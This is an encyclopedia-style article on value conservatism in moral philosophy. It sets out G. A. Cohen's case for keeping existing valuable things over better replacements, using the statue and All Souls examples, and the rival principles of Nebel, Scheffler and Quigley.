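# Conservatism about existing value: whether to keep what is valuable when something better could replace it

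## What does it mean to keep something when a better replacement is available?

Conservatism about value, or value conservatism, is the view that people have some reason to preserve valuable things that already exist, even when they could replace them with things of equal or greater value. It is a position in moral philosophy, not a party programme. Its best-known defender is the socialist philosopher G. A. Cohen, whose essay *Rescuing conservatism* (2011) describes the attitude as "a bias in favour of retaining what is of value", even when a replacement would be more valuable. T. M. Scanlon, Joseph Raz and Samuel Scheffler had published related ideas before him.

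Cohen's example is a fine statue. Suppose a town owns one made of bronze, and a sculptor offers to make a slightly better one. The only bronze available is in the statue itself, so the town would have to melt it down to get the new one.

Suppose a town could replace a beautiful old statue with a slightly more beautiful one, but the old statue would be lost. Someone who wants as much value in the world as possible will favor the replacement because it increases the total amount of beauty. A value conservative will answer that the town has a reason to keep the statue it has, and that a slight improvement is not enough to defeat that reason. In Cohen's view, a person who happily makes the exchange treats the old statue as a mere "vessel of aesthetic value".

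### The basic terms

The disagreement depends on the difference between a bearer of value, such as a statue, and the value it bears, which includes its beauty, its workmanship and whatever else makes it good. Someone who cares only about the value can regret an exchange only if the total value falls. Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, likens this outlook to the way we think about mass, since replacing one three-gram object with another loses no mass. Nebel also compares it with a view that some readers find in Plato's *Symposium*, where Diotima reasons that all beautiful people share the same beauty, so we should love beauty itself and not any of them. Few people love anyone in that way, and a value conservative thinks it would be a mistake to care about statues in that way too.

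We have no reason to keep many things when something better could replace them. Money, for example, has instrumental value, meaning it is good only as a means to something else. Nebel imagines that you pick up a ten-dollar bill from the footpath just as your own ten-dollar bill blows away and lands in the hands of the stranger who dropped the first. Neither of you has any reason to regret the exchange. Final value, by contrast, is the value a thing has for its own sake and not only for what it brings about.

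Philosophers often distinguish final value, which a thing has for its own sake, from intrinsic value, which it has because of its internal properties, such as a statue's shape. A dress that belonged to Princess Diana may have final value that isn't intrinsic, because the value comes from the dress's connection with her. Sass makes the same point in *Value Conservatism and Its Challenge to Consequentialism* with the pen Lincoln used to sign the Emancipation Proclamation. Cohen wrote of "intrinsic value" but used the term more loosely, for any value that is independent of consequences. Nebel argues that conservatism should use this broader notion, final value, because the dress also seems worth keeping.

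The town's adviser who recommends melting the statue is a consequentialist, someone who judges acts by their outcomes, and specifically a maximising one. Sass adopts the philosopher Peter Vallentyne's definition of maximising consequentialism, in which an action is permissible if and only if no available alternative has consequences with more total value. That value can include more than happiness. G. E. Moore and Hastings Rashdall, the "ideal" utilitarians of the early twentieth century, also counted goods such as beauty. Even so, Nebel notes that they seem committed to destroying beautiful works whenever doing so makes way for somewhat better ones.

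A conservative can still agree to melt the statue if the replacement is good enough. The reason to keep it is a *pro tanto* reason, one that counts for something but that other reasons can outweigh. Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, accordingly speaks of a limited bias and not of a defence of the status quo in every case. Bader (2013), in a review of Cohen's *Finding Oneself in the Other*, puts the idea in a formula. Let *x* be the value of the existing thing, *y* the value of the replacement, and Δ(*x*) the extra weight that the existing thing receives. Replacement is then justified only if

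*y* − *x* > Δ(*x*).

Suppose the old statue scores 100 and Δ(*x*) is 10. A new statue scoring 105 would bring a gain of only 5, so the town should keep the old one. A new statue scoring 115 would bring a gain of 15, so the town should replace the old one. For a maximiser, Δ(*x*) is zero, so any gain justifies replacement. These numbers are invented, and Cohen offered none. In an early draft quoted in *The Truth in Conservatism*, a Crooked Timber blog post by Harry (2007), Cohen asked readers not to expect him to say how far practice should honour the truth he had found when it conflicts with other truths.

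On Nebel's formulation of Cohen's view, every existing thing with final value gives us some reason to preserve it, but this leaves open what we ought to do all things considered. Sass proposes a narrower but stronger claim, that we *ought* to preserve some existing sources of value even when more valuable replacements are possible. Sass doubts that even the most extreme reactionary would say this of every source of value. For example, an artist can destroy one painting in the course of making a better one without doing anything objectionable.

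The mild claim leads to the strong one. If Δ(*x*) is above zero, some improvements are smaller than that, and we should turn them down if nothing else is at stake. Even a weak conservatism is therefore incompatible with maximising value as Moore and Rashdall understood it.

### What the view is not

People decline to replace things for many reasons, and a maximiser can share most of them. The town's case can't test anything unless it excludes those shared reasons.

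The sculptor might fail. If one casting in ten goes wrong and leaves the town with nothing, the promised statue has an expected value of 0.9 × 105 = 94.5, which is less than the old statue's 100. A maximiser would then keep the old statue out of caution, without any loyalty to it. The conservative philosopher Roger Scruton liked to start from the thought that "good things are easily destroyed, but not easily created", as McPherson reports in *Existential Conservatism*. This is sound advice, but a maximiser can follow it too, so suppose instead that the sculptor never fails and the town knows exactly what it will get.

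The exchange also has drawbacks, since somebody has to pay for the furnace, the square stands empty for a year, and people who grew up with the old statue grieve for it. If these drawbacks total 8 on the same scale, the exchange yields only 97 and the maximiser again rejects it. From here on, 105 is the new statue's score after the town has subtracted all such drawbacks, including grief.

Including grief in the sum is more contentious than it looks. Quigley bases a version of conservatism largely on attachment, arguing that because severing an attachment is painful, we have a reason to favour something that someone is attached to over something that no one is. On that account, when the town counts the grief, it already counts much of the conservative's reason. Cohen's main argument differs because it would apply even to a statue that nobody would miss.

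Defenders of tradition, usually citing Edmund Burke, often add that old practices hold knowledge that nobody can fully state, so a custom that has lasted for centuries may serve purposes its critics have overlooked. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conservatism* describes reliance on experience over abstract reason as a mark of the whole political tradition. But this argument uses the custom's age only as evidence that its apparent value of 100 is really, say, 110, and a maximiser who believed this would keep the custom for that reason alone. In the town, suppose that everyone knows everything the statue does for anyone and that the score of 100 covers it all. This is easy enough to imagine for a statue but nearly impossible for a legal system or a religion, which is why arguments about institutions so often mix up the two kinds of conservatism.

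In ordinary speech a conservative is someone on the political right, which Cohen was not. Michael Otsuka, in the *Editor's Preface* to the volume that contains Cohen's essay, records that Cohen never softened towards what he called "large-C Conservatism", the politics of Britain's Conservative Party and of the right in general. McPherson explains that this was because Cohen thought political conservatism conserves injustice, whereas his own small-c conservatism concerned matters other than justice. Scruton was a conservative in both senses, but McPherson finds no necessary connection between them. In the statue example, therefore, nobody's wages, rights or taxes depend on the statue, and the town's parties all admire it equally.

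Even if the gain of 5 were certain and already accounted for every loss, many people would still be reluctant to melt the statue. Sass compares an old building, valuable for its history and looks, with a new one that would be valuable for its convenient offices. The two are exactly equal in value once all gains and losses are counted, so a maximiser has to be indifferent between them. Yet it seems fitting to regret destroying the old building more than never putting up the new one. And if the reason to preserve is stronger than the reason to replace when the values are equal, it is hard to see why it should vanish when the new building is better by a tenth of a unit.

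This is suggestive, though far from a proof. As Sass acknowledges, a consequentialist can reply that people who feel this way have not really accepted the stipulation and still think the old building is worth more. Or the reluctance might be status quo bias, a tendency to prefer the current state of affairs because it is current. Bostrom and Ord's *The Reversal Test* (2006) sets out to eliminate this bias from applied ethics. The stipulations isolate the reluctance, but whether it is reasonable needs further argument.

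### Things, practices and standards

A statue is a convenient example because it is a single object in a single place, but much of what people hope to preserve is not. McPherson's list of what generations have built up and handed on includes political institutions, religions and moral precepts as well as works of art and literature. A reason to keep a painting may not apply to a moral precept.

Preserving a constitution can mean preserving any of three things. The first is the original document, which is a valuable thing in the same sense as the statue. The second is the practice of valuing the constitution, as when citizens and judges teach it, argue from it, swear to it and take offence when an official ignores it. The third is a standard of value, the ideals by which they judge one law good and another bad. Sass suggests that a constitution may have final value because it embodies a nation's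 ideals. This suggestion is about the constitution as a type, not any particular copy of it. Sass adds that replacing it may still make sense when times change.

Any of these can survive without the others. A bronze god can stand in a museum long after the last worshipper has died, and the visitors who admire its proportions are judging it by a standard that would have puzzled the people who prayed to it. A town could lose all its statues in a war and go on training sculptors, so that the practice outlives every object it once concerned. The philosopher Seana Shiffrin made a question of the difference in the title of an essay of 2013, *Preserving the Valued or Preserving Valuing?*

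It can make sense to preserve a kind of thing while letting its instances go. Nobody has a reason to hold on to one pleasant sensation when a more pleasant one is available. But in an example of Nebel's, human beings lose the capacity for sexual pleasure and become better able to enjoy intellectual pleasure. Nebel thinks we would have something to regret beyond any loss of value, even though no one need care about any particular sensation. Similarly, a conservative about a practice can accept changes in who takes part and which objects they care for, so long as the valuing goes on.

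Practices and things are still closely connected. Scheffler, in a passage that McPherson quotes, finds it hard to understand how human beings could have values without some impulse to conserve. A person who claimed to value sculpture but saw no reason to keep any sculpture in existence would be using the word "value" oddly.

The question is harder when the thing to be replaced is a standard. The town knew that the new statue was better by 5 because it judged both statues by the same standard. Bader's formula depends on this, since we can subtract *x* from *y* only if we measure them on the same scale. Where an old and a new standard disagree, we will usually see the new one as a decline if we judge by the old, and the old one as a mistake if we judge by the new. It is then unclear what it means to say that a better replacement is available, or who could say it.

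There are ways around the difficulty, but they raise other problems. People sometimes have grounds within their present standards for wanting to revise them, as when a society that prizes fairness comes to see that it has been unfair. Perhaps, too, some standards are more correct than others, whatever anyone believes. In either case, a standard begins to look less like a statue and more like a belief, because it can be mistaken. Keeping it while admitting that another is better might then be no more admirable than keeping a false belief out of fondness. And if people don't admit that the new standard is better, they need no special conservative reason to resist it, because as they see it they are just avoiding a loss. Value conservatism about standards must therefore hold that we have some reason to keep our standards even after granting that others are better.

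A change in people's standards also affects the objects and practices that depend on those standards. People who no longer value bronze figures will not feel they are losing anything when they melt them down, and they will let the practice of caring for them lapse without much thought. Anyone who wants a statue to last for many generations therefore has to think about how those generations will judge it.

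Later generations may be human descendants or beings of some other kind, and their values may be better than present ones and also very different. Does attachment to what is valuable now permit, or even require, the living to impose their own standards on these successors? Or should the living accept that their successors will judge for themselves, and may let go of much that people now cherish?

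## What did G. A. Cohen argue?

Cohen wrote his defence of conservatism in response to a proposal that All Souls, the Oxford college where he held a chair in social and political theory, accept outside funding. Few readers would have expected such a paper from him. He grew up among communists in Montreal. According to a British Academy memoir, he had published only one book when he won the chair, a defence of Karl Marx's theory of history. In a recollection that McPherson reprints, Scruton says that Cohen once refused to teach a seminar with him after Scruton published a book on conservatism. Cohen later came to like Scruton's writing on architecture and hunting, but he remained a socialist.

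The paper exists in several versions. A draft called *A Truth in Conservatism: Rescuing Conservatism from the Conservatives* was circulating by November 2007, when Harry recommended it to blog readers as a topic for Thanksgiving conversation. In March 2009, a few months before he died, Cohen sent a finished version to the editors of a volume in honour of Scanlon, published in 2011. That version doesn't mention All Souls. Otsuka explains in his *Editor's Preface* that others had persuaded Cohen that critics would mock the paper as special pleading for an elite institution, so he wrote about a fictional liberal arts college instead and cut a short section called "Identity and Tradition". Otsuka restored All Souls and the section for the 2012 collection *Finding Oneself in the Other* (some writers date it 2013), remarking that he was preserving something valuable that might otherwise be lost.

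The page numbers differ between the two printed versions. For example, Cohen's complaint that maximisers treat the bearers of value as "dispensable" is on page 212 of the 2011 version and page 155 of the 2012 one.

### Three grounds for keeping things

Cohen gives three grounds for the conservative attitude. He calls the first particular valuing, in which "a person values something as the particular valuable thing that it is", and not only for the value in it. His model is the love of people. We love our friends partly for their wit or kindness, but we wouldn't trade one of them for a wittier and kinder stranger. Cohen thinks something similar is true of statues and institutions, and that "valuable things command a certain loyalty".

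Personal valuing, by contrast, depends on a thing's special relation to the person who values it. A family that has lived in a draughty, badly planned house for thirty years has a reason to stay that a buyer doesn't have. Cohen traces this to our need to belong to something, and writes that "we cannot belong to something abstract".

People who grew up with the town's bronze statue may have both reasons to keep it. A foreigner who has only read about it has just the first, but Cohen thinks this is still a real reason. Richard Chappell's *Cohen-Conservatism revisited* (2008), a philosopher's blog post about a workshop where Cohen discussed the paper, describes another difference. As Chappell remembers the discussion, Cohen thought that only personal value gives us a reason to be especially glad that things turned out as they did. Parents can be glad that they had the children they had, and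 not others. But a lover of sculpture has no reason to think badly of a history in which the town acquired a better statue in the first place, even though it would be wrong to melt the existing statue to get the better one.

Cohen applies both grounds to humanity. Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2013), in *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement*, discuss a passage in which he asks whether we should use genetic manipulation to eliminate envy. Cohen would not want to remove all our bad features, partly because they belong to "the package" that makes human beings the particular valuable creatures they are. That reason falls under the first ground. We also have a personal reason, which is that "they are us".

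The third ground is accepting the given, which means taking some things as they come and not treating them as material to be improved. Cohen describes a man who has for some time been replacing defective bits of his body with perfect artificial substitutes. Much of him is already artificial, and he continues to inspect the flesh that remains, including some of his brain, and to replace whatever is defective. Each replacement is an improvement, yet Cohen calls the scene "ghastly". He also mentions Jesus in the Garden of Gethsemane, who first asks God to spare him and then accepts God's will. Cohen thought that giving up striving in this way was somehow connected to his conservatism, but he admitted that he had not yet worked out how.

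McPherson argues that accepting the given is the basis of the other two grounds, because the valuable things around us and our attachments to them are part of what we have been given. Cohen links the three only loosely, by saying that in each a person is "at peace" with the object, and he sets accepting the given aside as "too deep to explore here". If McPherson were right, Cohen's whole paper would rest on the idea he did least to defend. Bader's reading of the paper as mostly about particular valuing is safer.

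### The main argument

Cohen states the argument for particular valuing as three premises and a conclusion. With two linking steps added before the conclusion, it runs roughly like this:

1. A thing that is valuable in its own right is not a mere vessel of value. It is worth cherishing as the particular thing it is.
2. If a thing is worth cherishing, we have reason to regret its destruction as such, meaning that we have reason to regret losing the thing and not only the value it carried.
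3. People who care only about value see no reason for this regret. If a replacement makes up the lost value, they think there is nothing left to regret.
4. People who care only about value therefore treat the thing as a mere vessel, and fail to respond to it as it deserves.
5. If we have reason to regret a thing's destruction as such, we also have reason not to destroy it, and to keep it in existence if we can.
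6. So we have reason to keep a valuable thing even when something better could replace it.

Cohen supports the first two steps by looking at what it means to cherish something. A collector can sensibly decide to value a painting until something better comes along. But "I shall cherish this until something better comes along" can only be a prediction, not a decision to cherish. Someone who happily exchanges a Tintoretto for a slightly better Picasso never cherished the Tintoretto.

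A reader of Chappell's post replied that the argument depends entirely on the word "happily". People do give up things they cherish for better ones, with great regret, and it seems odd to tell them that they never cherished what they gave up. Chappell answered by distinguishing between giving up a good thing and passing one up. A collector who has neither painting could cheerfully choose the Picasso, so the paintings themselves don't make the choice painful. It becomes painful once the collector has the Tintoretto. Likewise, we might take a better-paid job over one where we would have made more friends, but few of us would give up an existing friend for the same money. I find this persuasive as a description of how people feel, but the role of already having the painting is awkward for Cohen, because it suggests that our connection with the painting matters, and not just its existence.

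The fifth step needs more support than Cohen gives it. Some valuable things, such as bonfires and shooting stars, are worth regretting when they go, yet we have no reason to make them last. Cohen says it is in their nature to disappear. Nebel accepts these cases but asks why we should regret losing a valuable thing when no value has been lost. Suppose you lose one of Princess Diana's dresses in acquiring another that is valuable in the same way and to the same degree. Nebel doesn't find it obvious that you have more reason for regret than if the dresses were only a means to something else. You may care about dresses like these for their own sake and still not mind which one you have. If so, a person can reject the vessel view without becoming a conservative.

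Readers also disagree about whether Cohen's view concerns how much value existing things have or how we should respond to that value. At the workshop, one participant argued that something must make it reasonable to prefer the lesser thing, perhaps its existence or its history with us, and that Cohen might as well say that this feature gives the thing extra value. The statue would then be the better choice once the town had counted that extra value. Chappell thought that Cohen could resist this by saying that his view is about the right response to value. But Bader reads the published paper as an account of extra value, because Cohen wants his view to be compatible with consequentialism and lets us weigh reasons for preserving different existing things against each other. Some of Cohen's phrases fit Chappell's reading better, such as his remark that it is "not right" to treat a valuable thing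 as a mere means.

### All Souls College

Cohen begins his discussion of conservatism with a joke. Someone asks him how many fellows of All Souls it takes to change a lightbulb, and he replies, "Change?!?" The college is his most developed example, and it is a harder case than the statue because an institution can change a great deal without being destroyed.

If outside money would let the college produce more research of the same quality, someone who sees the college as a device for producing research has no reason to refuse it. Cohen answers that people who set an institution's agenda must ask what the institution is, as well as what its goals are and how it can best achieve them. We can love an institution for its character, much as we can love people for who they are and not just for what they produce. The fellows also have a personal reason to protect that character, because together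 they make up the college.

Cohen opposes changes that would destroy All Souls' identity in what he calls a "vaguer but very important socio-cultural sense", even if they would bring about more value. The college could lose this identity even if its buildings, name and legal charter all survived. He wants it to remain "what (but not therefore exactly *as*) it is". Pugh and colleagues point out that the college has installed plumbing and electricity over the centuries without becoming a different kind of place. They contrast this with building a glass tower in the middle of the main quadrangle, which might be beautiful but would compromise what was there.

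The same test applies to the funding. A donor who pays to mend the roof and asks for nothing in return doesn't change the college's character, but a sponsor who chooses what the fellows study might, even if their work improved. Most real offers fall between these, and a series of small concessions could transform the college even if no single one seemed to. The fellows can't use Cohen's test to decide where to stop, or whether to restore the college's earlier character if they go too far.

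*Against Renaming Victoria* (2018), a blog post by a member of staff at Victoria University of Wellington, extends Cohen's idea to a university's name. The university's head had proposed dropping "Victoria" after 121 years, because people overseas confused the university with others of that name and a new name might help it rise in the rankings. The post concedes that a new name would hardly destroy the institution, and that almost nobody who talks about "Vic" is thinking of the queen. But it argues that the name now connects the stories people tell about their lives there, and that the promised gains are too small and uncertain to justify losing it. This is mostly an argument from personal value. Someone with no connection to the university would have little reason to care what it was called, whereas Cohen thinks even an outsider has some reason to want All Souls to survive.

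### How strong the reason is

Cohen writes that conservatism is "an expensive taste" because conservatives "sacrifice value in order not to ...". At some point the sacrifice is too great. Pugh and colleagues imagine a family with an old, arthritic dog, who could put it down and accept a livelier puppy from a friend. If they did, they would be failing to value the dog they have. If the dog were blind, deaf and in pain, it might be right to put it down, but the family should still lament the loss. Cohen's view can therefore affect how we should feel about a decision even when it doesn't change the decision.

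Cohen declined to say where that point lies, on the ground that philosophers like him care more about which ingredients go into the cake than about their proportions. Harry objected that the relative weight of two values is itself a philosophical question, and that people need an answer to it before they can act. In a comment on Harry's post, the philosopher Tom Hurka separated two claims that Cohen had combined: that philosophers take no interest in how values weigh against each other, and that they are no better than anyone else at *exact* comparisons. The first is false, since many have written about equality and utility, for example, but the second may be true. This helps Cohen only a little, because a town council would need at least a rough idea of the weight to decide anything using his argument.

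Bader reports that Cohen, drawing on comments by Hurka, thought conservatism can require us to preserve a thing, not just leave it alone. If a museum is on fire, we may have to rescue what is inside even if we didn't start the fire. If we can carry out only one of two statues, Cohen can tell us to save the better one, because he doesn't object to comparing the values of things that already exist. He objects to sacrificing them for things that would exist only because of the sacrifice.

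Cohen counts some future things as existing. He says that "future existents, and not just present ones" can be objects of respect or abuse. Suppose that a sculptor in the next town will finish a statue next year, whatever anyone else does. If we plan today to melt it down for something slightly better, we already treat it as a mere vessel for value. Cohen's point doesn't cover the statue that the sculptor offers to make from the town's old bronze, because that statue will exist only if the town chooses it. Bader infers that if the old statue will give way to a particular new one no matter what we do, both count as existing. If the bias towards each is equally strong, we then have no conservative reason to regret the change. Many people would mourn the old statue anyway, though perhaps for personal reasons.

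Cohen holds that "injustice lacks intrinsic value", so there is nothing in it to conserve. Pugh and colleagues report that, in his view, justice always overrides the conservative bias. At the workshop, one participant pointed out that we may now be glad the pyramids were built, even though nobody should have tolerated the slave labour at the time. A conservative can accept both judgements, because protecting the pyramids today doesn't protect slavery.

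The two are harder to separate at All Souls. A reader of Harry's post found it strange that a Marxist would praise the college's independence, which depends on investment income, without using the words "surplus value", Marx's term for what owners gain from other people's labour. McPherson has a more general objection. Cohen was a luck egalitarian, who thought that justice should remove inequalities due to luck, and McPherson doubts that someone who wants us to accept the given can also want to eliminate the effects of luck. Cohen can reply that he asked us to accept only *some* things as given, and that unjust inequalities are not among them. But if justice always comes first, and luck egalitarians are right about how much it covers, conservatism will settle far fewer questions than the example of the statue suggests.

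### Markets and large-C Conservatives

Cohen thought that Conservative politicians conserve injustice and also help to destroy what they say they love. He mocks them for praising warm beer and spinsters on bicycles in speeches, a theme of the British prime minister John Major, and then giving the American supermarket chain Wal-Mart "the keys to the kingdom". He says they regularly sacrifice the small-c conservatism that many of them sincerely hold for the sake of big wealth.

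The blog post *The Fundamental Tension in Modern Conservativism* explains the economics behind the joke. Markets create wealth by moving land, labour and capital to more efficient uses, so some of the factories, shops and communities that used them before disappear. Good things are lost along with bad ones, because prices don't reflect the difference. Individual shoppers can do little about this. They choose on price and quality, and few can foresee the combined effect of their choices. A town can therefore lose its high street to a supermarket even though no resident ever decided that the exchange was worth making.

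A Conservative can fairly reply that Cohen himself allows that large gains can outweigh the reason to preserve, and that cheaper food for poor families might be such a gain. The post also notes that many conservatives fear officials telling them what to do more than they fear what markets will destroy. How much markets destroy, and whether some mix of markets and other institutions could save most of what is good, are questions of fact. Still, a Conservative who gives this reply admits that something valuable is being lost and, on Cohen's view, ought to regret it. The complaint therefore works best against people who praise the old high street but treat its disappearance as no loss.

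### Is it only love?

In 2008 Chappell raised an early objection to the general principle. Almost everyone is biased towards the people they love, and would refuse to exchange them for others they would get on with even better. But this may show only that love shapes our preferences, in ways that are fortunate but not strictly rational. Even if love justifies parents in favouring their own child, it doesn't follow that a stranger has reason to favour an existing statue over a better one. Cohen's argument relies on the comparison with love, but he needs that comparison to hold for things that nobody loves, and it may not.

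Cohen can answer that he did not base the principle on love alone. He separated personal from particular valuing for this reason, and he claims that anything with intrinsic value is *worthy* of being cherished, whether or not anyone cherishes it. Chappell acknowledges that this claim has considerable appeal. But it is the claim in dispute, so Cohen needs cases in which we are inclined to keep an existing thing without being attached to it.

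Pugh and colleagues describe a case that counts against Cohen's view. They imagine that Michelangelo carved his *David* from a unique material, and could have made an even more beautiful *Eve* by destroying it. Most of us would want to keep the *David*. Now suppose there was enough material left over to make the *Eve* as well, but as soon as he finished it he thought of a still better sculpture, which he could make only by destroying the *Eve*. The *Eve* also exists and is beautiful, but it lacks the *David*'s long history of being seen and admired, and the case for replacing it seems much stronger. Cohen could reply that we still have some reason to keep the *Eve*, only a weaker one. Even so, the example suggests that much of our loyalty to the *David* comes from its history with us, and that mere existence adds rather little.

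Participants at the workshop raised similar problems. One observed that replacing a rosebush with an equally beautiful one does no harm, but replacing the whole garden seems to involve a loss. Cohen tried to explain away the judgement about the rosebush, but the participant thought it might be better to accept it and find out which valuable things are irreplaceable, and why. Another participant asked about valuable things so far away that no signal from them could ever reach us. If God told us that he had replaced them with better ones, hardly anyone would feel regret.

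Chappell's own example supports Cohen more. An Antarctic lake has been frozen over for thousands of years and contains organisms nobody has ever seen. Scientists could make them even more interesting by releasing a virus that causes beneficial mutations. Doing this is repugnant, even though nobody has grown attached to anything in the lake. But Chappell wonders whether we form a connection with the organisms by acting on them, since it seems less bad for God to improve them before anyone discovers the lake than afterwards.

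## Why would a thing deserve preserving beyond the value it holds?

Nobody loves the organisms in Chappell's frozen lake, so if we still have a reason to leave them as they are, it is puzzling where that reason comes from. Philosophers who share Cohen's conclusion disagree about the source, and Nebel sorts their answers into three principles. Existential conservatism, Nebel's name for Cohen's view, holds that we have a reason to preserve a thing simply because it exists and is valuable. Attitudinal conservatism, which Nebel attributes to Samuel Scheffler, holds that the reason comes from our valuing the thing. Object-affecting conservatism, Nebel's own proposal, holds that the reason comes from what is good for the thing itself. All three can explain why a town should keep a statue that everybody there loves, so we need more unusual cases to tell them apart.

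### Existence and value alone

Put in terms of final value, existential conservatism is this principle:

*If an existing thing has final value, we have reason to preserve it, even if something of equal or greater value could replace it.*

Nothing in the principle depends on us. A fine statue on an island that people abandoned centuries ago would qualify.

Cohen supports the principle by arguing that anyone who happily makes the exchange treats the old statue as a mere container for its value. Nebel agrees only in part, accepting that it is a mistake to care about a statue only for the sake of its beauty. A good response to a valuable thing has to suit the kind of value it has as well as the amount. The philosopher Robert Nozick similarly held that when we respond to someone's value, we act for that person's sake as well as for the sake of the value.

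But someone can care about the statue itself without insisting on keeping it. If value were the only proper object of concern, the town would be right to melt the old statue for a better one. Value isn't the only one, but it doesn't follow that the town would be wrong to melt the statue, because it may have another respectable motive for the exchange. In Nebel's example of the two dresses, someone who gives up one for the other can be thinking of Princess Diana the whole time, and never of value.

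Quigley reports Scheffler's example of a painter called Jill, who wants to paint new works. She isn't trying to increase the amount of art in the world, and she takes no special interest in preserving art. Quigley adds that Jill might even destroy one of her own canvases to make another that she knows will be worth less, which no maximiser would do. Jill cares about particular paintings, as Cohen thinks we should, but doesn't favour the ones that already exist. A defender of Cohen can say that she fails to give her finished work the loyalty it deserves, but that assumes what the argument about vessels was supposed to prove. Cohen took seriously a similar example from the philosopher Anca Gheaus, and wrote that if he reworked the essay he would put less emphasis on things that exist now.

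He could instead treat the principle as basic, something we can see to be true without deriving it from anything else. It would then have to fit our judgements about cases, and Nebel thinks it gives the wrong answer in several of them.

Sandcastles and chalk drawings on a footpath raise the same problem as Cohen's bonfires. If a chemist invented a spray that fixed chalk to stone forever, we would have no reason to spray every good drawing in the city. One defence of conservatism, adapted from what Seana Shiffrin says about conversations and musical performances, is that a permanent chalk drawing would no longer be the same valuable thing, or would be worth less, because part of its charm is that rain will wash it away. Nebel answers that if we let the drawing go because fixing it would lower its value, we seem to care about the value rather than the drawing, which is the attitude Cohen condemned.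 Nebel also argues that even if the spray left the drawing's value unchanged, we still wouldn't have a conservative reason to use it.

Pleasant sensations are a simpler counterexample, because nobody has reason to hold on to them when better ones are available. The warmth of a bath is good for its own sake, and it exists while you are in the bath, so the principle wrongly implies that you have some reason to keep it. Nebel restricts the example to purely sensory pleasures, because a parent who cut short the pleasure of a child's success to enjoy a good dinner would be responding badly to the child. The principle also doesn't support people who want to bring back something valuable they have lost.

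Someone might still think that a thing's existence matters a little when all else is equal. O'Brien's *Conservatism Reconsidered* (2021) tests this thought by comparing two histories of the universe, each without beginning or end. In one, a valuable thing has always existed until a certain moment, when something destroys it. In the other, the same thing begins to exist at that moment and lasts for ever. It exists for equally long in both, but only the first history contains a destruction. If the second seems better, that preference is evidence for existential conservatism.

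Quigley grants that the case isolates the thought but doubts that the thought explains much. Cohen said that everyone sane has the conservative disposition to some degree. Yet a person who thinks neither history is better, because all that matters is how long the thing lasts, doesn't seem insane. So whatever makes nearly everyone reluctant to trade in their friends, houses and statues is probably not a view about mirrored histories. Existential conservatism could still be true of value, but if Quigley is right, it has little connection to the attitude that made it attractive.

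### Valuing, attachment and acquaintance

We recognise many things as valuable without valuing them ourselves. A person who dislikes opera can admit that the local opera house is a fine institution, and yet feel nothing like the dismay they would feel if their favourite concert venue closed. Scheffler builds his conservatism on this difference. To value something, on his account, is partly to be open to certain emotions about it and partly to see oneself as having reasons to treat it in certain ways, including reasons to cherish and preserve it. When the thing really is worth valuing, we are right to see those reasons. Nebel states the resulting principle, attitudinal conservatism, roughly as follows:

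*If we value a thing, and it is worth valuing, we have reason to preserve it, even if something of equal or greater value could replace it.*

The principle doesn't mention existence, so Scheffler needs an argument for why valuing should favour what exists. Valuing something involves attachment to it, and attachment requires acquaintance, which we can have only with things that exist. People in the town can therefore value the bronze statue in their square, but they can't yet value the one the sculptor proposes to make from it, even if they would come to love the new one just as much. So when they choose, they have a reason to keep the existing statue that has no counterpart in favour of the new one.

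In *Why Worry About Future Generations?*, Scheffler (2018) also uses this disposition to explain why we care what happens to the people who come after us.

The cases that were problems for existential conservatism are less of a problem if our reason to preserve things is our attachment to them. Our attachment to a statue explains why we should regret losing it even when no value has been lost. Someone who loves a chalk drawing loves it partly as a thing that won't last, so they needn't see any reason to make it permanent. Hardly anyone is attached to an individual sensation of warmth, although we may well be attached to being creatures who can feel warmth. Jill isn't attached to her finished canvases, so she has no conservative reason of her own to spare them.

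The difficulties come from things we aren't attached to. Nebel doesn't value opera, Christianity, other people's children or Slavic literature, yet thinks it would be wrong to let them be destroyed if preventing it were easy, even to make room for things Nebel does value. The obvious reply, which Quigley calls convincing, is that other people value these things and would suffer from their loss, and we already have reason not to let others suffer.

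But it doesn't cover every case, because losing one thing can make room for another that is better for the person who loses it. Suppose your neighbour loves an old garden. Developers will destroy it unless you make a phone call, and the new garden they plant will eventually mean slightly more to your neighbour than the old one did. If the benefit of the new garden outweighs the loss of the old one, the change does your neighbour no net harm. Nebel thinks you should still make the call. If that's right, the garden gives you a reason other than sparing your neighbour a net harm. A defender of attitudinal conservatism could reply that you should call because your neighbour would want you to. But this adds a principle about respecting people's wishes, and doesn't show that the garden itself gives a reason to someone who doesn't value it.

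Some valuable things have no admirers. A great painting might lie in an attic without anyone noticing its greatness, and the people who live near an ecosystem might not appreciate it. Destroying either would not break anyone's attachment. We can say that people *ought* to value the painting, but the principle gives reasons only to people who do value it.

The problem is worse for distant things. If valuing requires acquaintance, nobody can value a wilderness that no one has reached or a planet that no one has seen. Nebel thinks we would have reason to preserve such places if we could, even if destroying them made way for more beautiful ones. The workshop example, in which God replaces things beyond the reach of any signal, suggests the opposite. Perhaps the examples differ because we could destroy Nebel's wilderness, and it is easier to feel responsible for what we would do than to mourn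 what happens out of sight. If so, acquaintance doesn't explain the difference.

Quigley defends Scheffler's general approach by questioning whether a theory of conservatism has to explain any of this. The idea that a planet deserves moral concern for its own sake is controversial. Most people happily eat factory-farmed pigs and cows, which have a far stronger claim to such concern than a planet or a painting. Even if remote planets do deserve concern, Cohen wanted to explain a common attitude, and feelings about unobserved planets are uncommon. How people treat pigs is poor evidence of what they have reason to do. But Quigley is right that a theory can explain our loyalty to the things around us without settling what we owe to distant planets.

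The appeal to acquaintance also has trouble explaining why many people value parts of their heritage that vanished before they were born. They can't be acquainted with these things if acquaintance requires a thing to exist at the same time as us. Scheffler could say that they value their idea of the past. But we also have ideas of the future, some of them vivid, and if valuing an idea were enough to create reasons, we might have as much reason to build what we imagine as to protect what we have. Nebel thinks this threatens the view, because conservatives are supposed to treat actual things differently from merely possible ones.

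### What is good for the thing itself

Nebel agrees with Cohen that it is a mistake to care only about value, but disagrees about the source of the mistake, which Nebel thinks is a wrong idea of what value is. On Moore's view, goodness is a single property found in many places, and your own good is some of that property located in your life. If that were so, nobody could object to moving it to a better container. Nebel denies that all value is of this kind and describes two other kinds.

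Status-value belongs to things worth caring about for their own sakes. Followers of Immanuel Kant mean this kind of value when they say that people have dignity and not a price. It is a standing, not an amount, so it makes no sense to try to produce as much of it as possible. The other kind of value is a thing's own good. Your life can go better or worse for you, and we have reason to want it to go better. Your good may come in amounts, but it remains yours, and no one can combine it with a stranger's to make the good of some larger whole.

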